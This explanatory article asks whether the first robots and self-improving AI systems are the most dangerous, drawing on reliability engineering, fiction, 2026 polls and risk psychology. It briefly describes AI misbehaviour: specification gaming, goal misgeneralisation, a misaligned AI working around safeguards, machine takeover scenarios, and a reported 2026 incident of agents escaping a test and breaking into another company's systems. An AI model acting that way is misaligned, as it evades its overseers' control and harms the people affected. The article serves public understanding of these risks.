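# Will the first robots and self-improving machines go wrong? Public fear, the record of new technologies and the first generations of advanced AI

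## What does it mean to say that the first machines will go wrong?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under the control of a program. A self-improving system is a program that changes its own code, its own training or its successor to perform better. Many people expect both to be dangerous, especially at first, before anyone has had time to find out what goes wrong. Engineers hold a milder form of this belief about nearly everything they build. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich remarked in passing in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that virtually no new device or software works the first time.

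The stakes may be higher with artificial intelligence (AI) than with a new household appliance, because some researchers think that the first sufficiently capable system could do irreversible harm. Engineers commonly say that the first machines of a new kind go wrong, but whether this supports the researchers' fear depends on what "first" and "go wrong" mean.

### Three meanings of "first generation"

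"First generation" can refer to the first units off a production line. Their faults are defects in individual machines, such as a bad solder joint. These faults overlap with what reliability engineers call infant mortality, the high failure rate of newly made units, but infant mortality also affects the ten-thousandth unit in its first weeks of use.

The phrase can also refer to the first version of a design. A fault in the design affects every unit, however carefully the factory made it, until somebody finds the fault in use and corrects it. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate "reliability growth".

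"The first machines" can also mean the first of any kind to reach a given level of ability, such as the first to do a scientist's whole job.

A machine may be first in one of these senses but not the others. When a carmaker moves an old model to a new factory, the first cars built there are first units of a mature design. A chatbot in its sixth version has had years of corrections, but it may still be the first machine to reach some level of skill, and then nobody has experience of what that skill lets it do. Software hardly has first units, since the first copy and the millionth contain the same instructions.

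When engineers say that first machines go wrong, they mostly mean first designs, while fears about advanced AI are mostly about the first machine to reach a given ability. An argument from one to the other needs an extra step, which people often leave out.

### Malfunction and misalignment

A machine malfunctions when a broken part, design flaw or programming error stops it from doing what its builders made it to do. A misaligned machine works competently but pursues something its builders did not intend.

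The British statistician I. J. Good, who had helped to build and run some of the earliest electronic computers, recalled a cliché of the period, that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. Computers then went wrong "very frequently", Good wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), but even then "they did not do anything intelligent".

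Misalignment looks quite different. AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* recounts an experiment from 2002 in which the engineers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary method to design hardware automatically. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, and they set a criterion that rewarded an oscillating output. They got the output. The circuit, however, was a kind of radio receiver, and it was picking up a signal from a computer nearby. No component had failed. (The essay also warns against the best-known story of this type, about a neural network that learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy when its builders wanted it to spot tanks. Nobody has ever traced that network, and the story is probably a legend.)

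The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways such results arise. In goal misspecification, people give the system a goal that imperfectly matches the one they have in mind, as Bird and Layzell did. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still navigated well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location.

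The popular phrase "running amok" covers all of this. *Amok* comes from Malay, where it describes a person who attacks others in a frenzy. The phrase is misleading for a robot arm that swings because of a faulty sensor, since the arm has no motive, and for a program that efficiently pursues the wrong goal, since the program is not in a frenzy. Someone who hears that new robots often break down can then easily conclude that they often turn on people. Official terms are sometimes too broad as well. The summary of the 2026 safety report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) puts both unreliability and a possible loss of control in a single category, "malfunctions".

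In March 2015, Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, distinguished for the press between AI that makes mistakes and AI that sets out to destroy humanity. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for work on AI safety, and newspapers were running many stories about machines that might destroy humanity. Dietterich welcomed the money but disputed the emphasis on destruction. He said people were about to hand driving, rescue work and weapons to enormously complex algorithms, and Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, quotes him as saying that "the biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". He pointed out that a computer that beats people at chess can still make a wrong move. He thought the idea of machines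 becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate humans was more science fiction than fact. He wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors.

So Dietterich expected malfunction, but the alternative he dismissed was a rather extreme one. Bird and Layzell's circuit was neither self-aware nor hostile. Dietterich plainly knew that machines could go wrong in this way, because *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a viewpoint he wrote with the computer scientist Eric Horvitz the same year, lists programming errors as one class of risk and "the Sorcerer's Apprentice" as another. In their example of the latter, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. They observed that many of the darkest stories about superintelligent machines are versions of the same problem.

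Recent experiments give Dietterich's press statement some support. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides the errors of AI models into bias, which goes in the same direction on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A model that steadily pursues a wrong goal should mostly show bias. The researchers found that variance made up a larger share of the errors as models reasoned and acted for longer, and that smarter models did not consistently have a smaller share. They concluded that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, with no stable goal behind the failure. The experiments do not show which kind of error does more damage, and the conclusion about advanced systems extrapolates from today's models.

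*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, takes the opposite view on damage. AGI means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The plan treats severe harm from AI mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment or deliberate misuse. Mistakes arise because the real world is complex, and developers have ordinary remedies: more capable systems, automatic checks on each action, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and staged deployment (release to few users or under tight limits at first). The plan assumes that a misaligned AI acts as an adversary, so it could presumably work around some of those remedies.

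Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The plan counts an AI as misaligned only if it knows that the developer did not intend what it is doing. By that definition, the agent that ignored the coin only made a mistake. The wider definition, competent pursuit of something unintended, is more useful for comparing machines across history, because most of them have no knowledge of anyone's intentions.

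### Good's first ultraintelligent machine

The idea that the first machine of a certain ability might matter more than all its successors goes back to Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

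Good supposed that the machine might explain to its builders how to control it, not that they would already know. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, says that writers who quote the passage often drop this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, which makes human survival depend on building such a machine early. Good reversed himself in a biographical note of 1998, where he suspected that "survival" should now be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had quoted Good's passage with the condition intact and objected that so intelligent a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

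Good's argument also changes what it means to be first. He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably from artificial neural circuitry, and he expected such machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess. People ordinarily find the faults in the first version of a product and then issue a second. In Good's sequence the first machine would do this instead, so reliability growth would continue only if it found and corrected the faults that its builders cared about.

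A machine that could design other machines would still be a long way from setting off an intelligence explosion. By Dietterich's account, it would have to repeat four steps. It must run experiments on the world, since reasoning alone rarely extends knowledge. It must discover new simplifying structures, because the computation needed to solve most interesting reasoning problems grows exponentially with their size, and only such structures can avoid that growth. It must design new computing devices and algorithms that exploit what it has found. And it must give those creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich saw no danger of a chain reaction in the first three steps. The fourth, reproduction with autonomy, worried him, though in 2015 he knew of no system that did it. As a safeguard, he proposed limiting the resources that a design system can give to what it designs,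 as engineers do whenever they test a new device.

Dietterich expected almost all the "offspring" to fail, like any other new software. In this setting failure is the safe outcome and the danger comes from the rare descendant that works, so a high early failure rate alone is not evidence of early danger.

### The three claims

The common expectation about first machines contains three claims, and somebody could accept any one of them and reject the others.

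1. **Frequency:** early machines fail more often than later machines of the same kind.
2. **Severity:** the failures of early machines are catastrophic.
3. **Transfer:** the first advanced AI systems will share both traits.

Failure records can test the frequency claim if someone also counted the machines in use. Testing the severity claim requires records of how much harm each failure did and whether people could repair it. Good's early computers fit the frequency claim but are not evidence for the severity claim. The transfer claim is an argument by analogy, and no record can test it directly before the machines exist. Supporting it requires a reason to think that the first system to reach a new level of ability will behave like the first version of a rocket or a reactor. If the predicted failure is misalignment, a further reason is required, because most of the historical record concerns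 malfunction.

### Counting the harm

Even a correct answer about frequency does not reveal when a technology does the most harm. Total harm is a product of three quantities:

*harm per year = machines in use × failures per machine per year × harm per failure*

Suppose there are 100 copies of a new kind of machine. Each fails once in 10 years, and every 100 failures cause one death on average. Decades later, a million of the machines are in use. Each now fails only once in 10,000 years, but people have given them more important work, and every 10 failures cause one death on average.

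| | Early machines | Later machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures per machine per year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures per year, all machines | 10 | 100 |
| Deaths per failure | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per year, all machines | 0.1 | 10 |
| Deaths per machine per year | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

In these invented figures, a person who works beside one machine is a hundred times safer with the later model, but society suffers a hundred times as many deaths. The claim that the first machines were the most dangerous is therefore true of the risk from each machine but false of total deaths, so any comparison between generations has to specify which it measures.

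The averages can mislead in other ways. A figure of 0.1 deaths per failure could mean one death in every ten failures, or a single failure in a thousand that kills a hundred people. Identical software makes the second pattern more likely, because every copy has the same flaws and a million machines may fail on the same afternoon. A program that copies itself also increases the number of machines in use without anyone deciding to add them. Using a yearly average assumes that people will have more years to count the failures and make repairs. That assumption does not hold at what some writers call the first critical try, the first time a failure would be so bad that nobody could try again.

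## Why do people expect new robots to be dangerous?

People expected artificial beings to harm their makers long before there were robots. The best-known version of this idea is Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein, a science student, brings an artificial man to life and runs away in fear. The creature learns to speak and write, is rejected everywhere, and persuades Frankenstein to make it a companion. Partway through the work, Frankenstein imagines the two creatures having offspring, and he destroys the unfinished female while the first creature watches. In revenge, the creature kills Frankenstein's best friend and his bride.

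An essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University points out that film versions of Frankenstein encourage audiences to think the creature is evil by nature, whereas Shelley's creature becomes dangerous only because its maker, who gave no thought to the consequences of making it, abandons it. The creature reasons well and comes to want things that Frankenstein never intended, so the novel is closer to a story of misalignment than of malfunction.

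A companion essay from Aberystwyth University follows the theme through later fiction, where it splits into two plots. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" (1893), the danger comes early, when a chess-playing machine that is the only one of its kind strangles the man who built it. In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), the danger comes from later machines. Its philosophers persuade their country to destroy its machines because they fear that machines will evolve until they become conscious and supplant people, who are "daily giving them greater power".

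The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company manufactures artificial workers. The robots obey at first, and the early trouble comes from what people use them for, including war. Eventually they become conscious, rebel and kill every human but one. In Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes calls the play the prototype for a succession of stories and films in which scientists lose control of what they have made.

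*R.U.R.* nonetheless poorly illustrates the idea that the first machines are the most dangerous. According to Haynes, one early creature kills its inventor, the elder Rossum. But the robots that destroy humanity are a later design, simplified and mass-produced, and they do it after the company has sold them all over the world. In terms of the sum at the end of the last section, the harm comes when very many machines are in use.

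In American magazine fiction of the 1920s and 1930s, robots mostly turned against their makers. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who was reading these magazines in the 1930s, summarised their stock story in *The Rest of the Robots* (Asimov, 1964) as "robots were created and destroyed their creator", and printed the phrase three times in a row to show how tired of it he had become. He blamed the First World War for reviving the theme. Science had supplied the explosives, the aircraft and the poison gas, and the evil or foolish scientist became a stock character soon afterwards.

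### The robot that shot its inventor

In September 1932, newspapers across the United States reported that a robot had shot its inventor, just as in the stock story. Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) retells the version most readers saw. A British inventor, Harry May, had placed a gun in the hand of his two-ton robot, Alpha, and crossed the room to set up a target. Alpha stood up behind him and took aim. May raised a hand to protect his face, and the gun went off. Many papers quoted him as saying he had always felt the robot would turn on him one day.

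An editorial in the *Ruston Daily Leader* of Louisiana, which Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* reprints in full, compared the event with *Frankenstein* and concluded that "Life has imitated art once more." Slate quotes a passage from the same editorial but attributes it to Bruce Catton, writing in an Ohio newspaper a day later. The two papers probably printed the same syndicated column, so the number of papers that carried the story is a poor guide to how many people had checked it.

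According to Slate, the gun went off by accident while May was putting it into the robot's hand, and the powder gave him a minor burn. *Shot by Robot* (1932), printed at the time in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, gives a fairly similar account. It says the cartridge was a blank and May's hand was near a hole in the barrel that let the gas escape. It calls the burn severe, but neither account mentions a bullet wound or a robot getting to its feet.

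Alpha may have been unable to decide anything. May said it responded to speech and suggested that someone in the audience had set off the mechanism by speaking. David Buckley, who keeps a catalogue of early robots, concludes in *Alpha* (2013) that a hidden assistant almost certainly operated it from offstage. When May brought Alpha to Macy's department store in New York in 1934, Time's *Science* column described it sitting on a dais with its feet bolted to the floor and a revolver in its fist.

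So the robot's attack was false, though an accident with a gun did take place. The confusion suited May, who got excellent publicity by telling reporters that he would continue his demonstrations because stopping would make it look as if Alpha had become his master. Newspapers were credulous about harmless robots too. Gizmodo's *Rupert the Robot (1938)* describes a man in make-up who posed as an automaton, smoking and pouring drinks at the Savoy hotel in London. The papers believed he was a real robot, and one put his cost at $20,000.

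Slate attributes the public's readiness to believe in Alpha's attack to the Great Depression. Unemployment in the United States reached nearly 25% by 1933, and robots became a symbol of the machines that people blamed for it. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians had spent more than $500,000 on a campaign against recorded music, with newspaper advertisements showing menacing robots. Gizmodo Australia, citing a book by Virginia Postrel, gives an estimate that by the end of the Depression about a quarter of jobless Americans thought they had lost their jobs to automation. There were optimists, such as the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, who foresaw an industrial utopia, but Slate observes that they tended to be well off.

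The story's plot cannot have come from the Depression, because Čapek had put it on stage eight years before the crash of 1929 and Shelley had published it a century before that. The Depression is still a plausible reason for the story's large audience.

### Asimov's reply

Asimov called the fear that robots will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". He objected to the stock plot based on this fear, as Eando Binder had before him. In Binder's 1939 story "I, Robot", people blame a gentle robot named Adam Link for the accidental death of the scientist who built him. Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realises why everyone is hunting him. Asimov read the story, and two months later he began writing his own stories about sympathetic robots.

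In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov argued that people try to reduce the danger of everything they make. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wires have insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. He saw a robot as one more artefact, and reasoned that if engineers could build a machine that imitates human thought, they could also build safeguards into that thought. He conceded that the result "may not be perfect (what is?)", but expected it to be as safe as people could make it.

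This is a good answer to the belief that building a robot is a kind of sacrilege that invites punishment, which was Asimov's main target, but a weaker one to people who worry about first machines in particular. Knife makers fit hilts because everyone already knows that a blade can cut the hand holding it. The designers of the first machine of a new kind know much less about what it will do, and they can only guard against dangers they have foreseen or already met. A hilt also protects only the person holding the knife, just as a robot's perfect obedience to a murderer would not protect the victim.

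Asimov also assumed that engineers would design the robot's thinking. The novelist Robert Sawyer objects in *On Laws of Robotics* that this means imagining people creating intelligent machines all at once, from nothing, with the rules already built in. Developers today train AI models on data rather than writing out the models' reasoning step by step, so they have no obvious place to insert a rule.

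The best evidence against the reply is in Asimov's own fiction. He gave his robots three built-in laws, which Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, describes as engineering safeguards:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

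"Runaround" (1942), the story that introduced the laws, is about what happens when they conflict. On Mercury, two engineers casually order a robot to fetch some selenium, which they need to survive. The selenium lies near a hazard, and the manufacturer has strengthened this model's Third Law because the robot was expensive. The danger outweighs the weak order when the robot gets close, so it retreats until the order outweighs the danger again. It ends up circling the selenium pool at the distance where the two laws balance, while the engineers run out of time. Each safeguard works as its designers intended, but they failed to foresee how the safeguards would interact.

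The roboticists Murphy and Woods (2009) find that the robots in Asimov's stories usually behave logically but often fail to do the right thing, because the situation requires a subtle judgement, such as which law takes priority or what counts as harm.

"Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (1942) is even more awkward for Asimov, since he offered it as an example of people persecuting a harmless machine. AL-76 is a mining robot designed for the Moon that gets lost in Virginia. The country people who shout, run and shoot at it are being unreasonable. But the people at the company that made it, who know it best, also come close to panic, and they have a better reason. One of the company's mathematicians explains that the robot's brain suits only a lunar environment, so that on Earth "there's no telling what its reactions will be."

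Haynes observes that when Asimov's robots go wrong, the cause is almost always a human failure of perception or logic. Robots that are not at fault can still be dangerous, and human error is also the usual cause of design flaws in real machines.

Asimov changed the way many authors wrote about robots. Waldrop claimed in 1987 that, because of him, readers now almost never met robots that turned mindlessly on their masters. This was perhaps true of respectable science fiction in print, but *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humanity, had come out three years earlier.

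### What the public says now

Polling organisations have asked Americans about AI many times in 2026 and have mostly found worry. Between 22 and 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Most of the rise in concern since 2021 came between 2022 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the concerned share at 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave most people their first direct experience of such a system, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

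"Concern" is a mild word, and it covers worries about jobs, schools and electricity bills as well as dangerous machines. In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults about harm more directly in March. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year before.

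Two polls in September measured something closer to the fear in the stories, that machines will turn on people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, but a professor at the university's computing school, commenting on the results, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to do harm.

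Poll results on human extinction from AI vary widely with the wording of the question. In 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 people how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs reports the result of a smaller YouGov survey from late 2024. In 2026, Jain asked registered voters whether extinction was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), and an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked how high the risk was (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The sample size for Quinnipiac's September poll comes from a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

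| Source | When | Sample | What the pollsters measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| MarketingProfs (YouGov data) | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
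| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | 1,202 respondents | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to humanity's existence | 73% |
| The Pulse of NH (Ipsos data) | Autumn 2026 | US adults | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |

A person can be somewhat concerned about an event without thinking it likely, so the 73% and 27% figures may reflect similar public opinion. Only the two YouGov figures can be fairly compared over time. They fell, although YouGov found this concern rising again during 2025. Quinnipiac's high figure came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. The incident may have raised the figure, but Quinnipiac also asked a different question from YouGov's.

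Voters do not seem to act on the more extreme answers. Jain found that only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues, and that a quarter of all voters both thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. Some of this group probably do not hold their view on extinction the way they hold an opinion about food prices, and are agreeing with a familiar idea when somebody reads it out to them.

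None of these pollsters asked whether early AI systems or robots would be more dangerous than later ones. Nearly all their questions were about AI in general. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data are rare, and one of the few recurring surveys it found is about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, which concerns ability rather than danger. The closest questions are about speed and precaution. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of adults held that view, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People who give these answers may well believe that the first advanced systems will arrive before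 the safeguards do, or they may simply fear for their jobs.

### Do people who know more about AI fear it less?

In 2024 Pew asked 1,013 AI experts and the public whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI. It found that 51% of the public were more concerned, compared with 15% of the experts, while 47% of the experts were more excited, compared with 11% of the public. However, Pew found its experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences, and people who choose to spend their careers on a technology are likely to be more enthusiastic about it than others.

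On extinction, the difference between insiders and outsiders shrinks or reverses. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. The figure was 43% among those who had ever worked in the technology industry, many of whom have no special knowledge of AI. In the YouGov survey of late 2024, 36% of all respondents feared that AI would end humanity, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, and with 1,110 respondents in total this group was probably small. Still, these figures do not support the idea that the fear of extinction is simply ignorance.

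### Dread, unfamiliarity and early mistakes

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic gave the standard account of why people fear some technologies out of proportion to the deaths they cause. He described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly each seemed. The ratings varied mostly along two dimensions. The first, dread, is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable and have the potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. The second, unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects.

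When members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students each ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, both groups put nuclear power first, but experts put it twentieth. The experts' judgements followed estimates of yearly deaths quite closely, while the laypeople also considered how bad an accident could become. This was not necessarily a mistake, because a record of few deaths so far is weak evidence about a technology whose worst accident has not happened yet.

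Advanced AI would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, but the two lead to different predictions about public concern. In Pew's surveys, concern did not fall after 2023, even though people were getting used to AI. It should have fallen if they feared AI mainly because it was unfamiliar. Slovic found that dread was the better predictor of how risky people judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted it regulated, and daily use of a chatbot does little to reduce dread of a catastrophe.

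Slovic also explained why a small accident with a new machine can frighten people more than a large one with an old machine. A train crash that kills many people disturbs society relatively little, because people think they understand trains. A minor accident in an unfamiliar system seems like a sign of worse to come. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time but had enormous consequences for the nuclear industry. May's burnt hand is a smaller example, an ordinary gun accident that became a national story because a robot was involved.

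Seeing a machine make early errors also reduces people's trust in it. In experiments for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, with money depending on the accuracy of the forecasts. One task was to predict business students' performance from their application data. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make forecasts, some the human, some both and some neither. The model was more accurate than the human but still made errors. Participants who had seen it perform lost confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

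The experiments suggest that people judge a machine harshly for errors they would forgive in a person. If first versions make more errors than later ones, the public may form its opinion of a technology when it is least reliable and be slow to revise it. However, the experiments concerned forecasts, and nobody was in physical danger. They also do not explain the fear of robots that have yet to be built, since the participants most willing to use the model had never seen it make a mistake.

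### Is the fear Western?

If the fear came from *Frankenstein* and the stories it inspired, it should be weaker where people grew up with different stories. Japan is the usual example, because its popular fiction includes many friendly robots. In *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (Robohub, 2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy names Frédéric Kaplan's *Who is afraid of the humanoid?* (2004) as the baseline account of cultural differences and the influence of popular media. Kaplan argued that Westerners define what is special about humans partly by comparing them with machines, so each advance in machines feels like a threat to human identity. He thought this was much less true in Japan.

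Survey results do not fit the contrast between a robot-friendly Japan and a fearful West very well. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans, who had grown up with *The Terminator*, had the most positive attitudes, and the Mexicans had the most negative. People who had previously had contact with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, tended to have a better opinion of robots. About half the participants came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts and the rest from universities, so the national averages may not represent each country's population. The study is better evidence against a simple contrast between Japan and the West than for any particular ranking of countries.

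Researchers have since built a questionnaire to measure the "Frankenstein syndrome" and used it across cultures, but Murphy says people endlessly debate whether such a complex really exists.

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. This seems at odds with Bartneck's finding that Americans were friendly towards robots. But the two studies are almost twenty years apart, and Bartneck asked about a robot in the room, while Pew asked about the spread of AI through daily life. Stories cannot easily explain the change, because Americans had already seen the films by 2007.

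### Does the fear follow evidence or fiction?

The plot certainly came before the evidence, since Shelley and Čapek had no robots to observe. When a real accident occurred in 1932, newspapers rewrote it until it matched the plot. People still draw on fiction to talk about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press about a film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to it. But his main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. The musicians' robot posters of 1930 suggest that people have long described economic fears as fears of violent machines.

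Fiction alone also doesn't explain why more people worry about hacking and job losses than about extinction. In the Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk to many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. By then AI agents had broken into a company's computers, and no AI had come close to ending humanity. The ranking fits this record, but that doesn't show that people based their answers on it.

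Politics also matters. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, although both groups had presumably watched the same films and could read about the same incidents. CBS News found that views did not closely follow party, so the size of the divide seems to depend on the question.

The fear could still be correct, since people can learn a justified worry from a bad film and experts can be calm for poor reasons. The stock plot is probably most misleading about what happens after the first failure. In the magazines, the first robot kills its inventor, so nobody builds an improved version. But Harry May's hand healed, and he went on exhibiting. By 1935 Alpha, still holding a pistol, was at the world's fair in San Diego.

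## Why do first versions of a machine fail more often?

Weak individual units and design faults both make the failure rate start high and then fall, so people easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. Only evidence of design faults supports the claim that first designs fail more often than later ones.

### Weak units and the bathtub curve

Reliability engineers often plot a product's failure rate against its age and get a curve shaped like the cross-section of a bathtub. During the early period, called infant mortality, the rate falls as the defective units fail. It then stays level for a long period while failures happen at random, and rises at the end as parts wear out.

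The failure rate can fall even if no machine improves. Suppose a factory ships 1,000 machines, and 50 of them have a bad solder joint. Each bad machine has a 50% chance of failing in any given week, and each sound machine has a 0.1% chance. In the first week about 26 machines fail, and 25 of those are bad. By the tenth week hardly any bad machines remain, and only about one machine fails. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of about 25, even though nobody has repaired anything and the surviving machines are no more reliable than when they left the factory.

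Some manufacturers run new machines at the factory for a while before shipping them, so that early failures happen there instead of with customers. Engineers call this burn-in, and it works as well for the tenth model as for the first. Infant mortality is therefore a reason to distrust newly built machines of any model, not just the first.

The curve fits some machines well. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US commercial space launches, issued draft guidance titled *Probability of Failure Analysis*. According to the guidance, reused rocket hardware has historically followed all three stages. The boosters that have flown most may be more likely to fail, because they are the first to show how the parts wear out.

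The bathtub curve has weaknesses as a general law, though. It describes a population, so the owner of one machine cannot use it to learn whether that machine is getting better or merely wasn't one of the bad ones. Many products also don't follow the whole curve. People often throw away electronics before they wear out, and software has neither weak copies nor parts that wear. The curve is least useful for a fault that all the machines share. If an error in a clock program stops every unit on its hundredth day, a week of burn-in will not reveal it, and a customer who replaces the broken machine with a new one will find that the new one also stops after a hundred days.

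### Faults that every unit shares

A standard model of reliability growth, in which engineers correct a design's faults as they find them, comes from the engineer J. T. Duane, who proposed it in 1964, and from Larry Crow, who later gave it a statistical form:

*N(T) = λT^β*

*T* is the total operating time of all the machines of one design, and *N(T)* is the number of failures expected by then. The constant *λ* sets the scale, and the exponent *β* shows whether the design is becoming more reliable. If *β* is 1, failures occur at a constant rate, because nobody is correcting the faults or the corrections do not work. If *β* is below 1, failures occur less and less often. If it is above 1, the design is getting worse.

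The failure rate at any moment is the slope of this curve, *λβT^(β−1)*. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the number of failures is simply the square root of the operating hours:

| Total operating hours | Failures so far | Current failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

At 100 hours the machines fail about once every 20 hours, and at 10,000 hours about once every 200, so the early machines are less reliable. But 90 of the first 100 failures happen after the first 100 hours, because the machines run for much longer after that point. Reliability also improves slowly, since each tenfold fall in the failure rate takes a hundred times as much operating time. This is roughly what one would expect if the most common faults appear first. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours has only about a 1% chance of appearing in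 the first 100.

The failure rate in the table falls because engineers keep correcting faults, and age alone would not lower it. If they stopped at 100 hours, the rate would stay at 0.05, and the next 9,900 hours would bring 495 failures instead of 90. For the rate to keep falling, someone has to notice each failure, work out its cause and change every machine that has the fault, without adding new faults. This isn't always possible. Engineers who lose a space probe, for example, may never learn the cause.

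Engineers also have to estimate *β* from failures they have already seen, so they can't use the model to predict how a machine will behave before the first one runs. And the model assumes that people keep using the machine in much the same way. If they give it harder work, faults that never mattered before can cause failures, and the old record no longer predicts new failures well.

### The first flights of new rockets

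Rocket launch records are a good test of these explanations because they include successes as well as failures. They also help separate the two mechanisms. Most of the rockets flew only once, so each launch was a new unit's first use. Infant mortality therefore affects a design's fiftieth launch as much as its first and cannot explain why the first is more likely to fail. The cause must be something that changes between those launches, such as the design or the factory's methods.

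The FAA's draft attributes the higher failure rate of first flights to design defects, deficient processes and manufacturing defects, all of which are more likely to show up then. Some manufacturing defects are cases of infant mortality, but others affect every unit, as design faults do. If workers install a valve wrongly because their instructions are wrong, every rocket will have the defect until somebody corrects the instructions.

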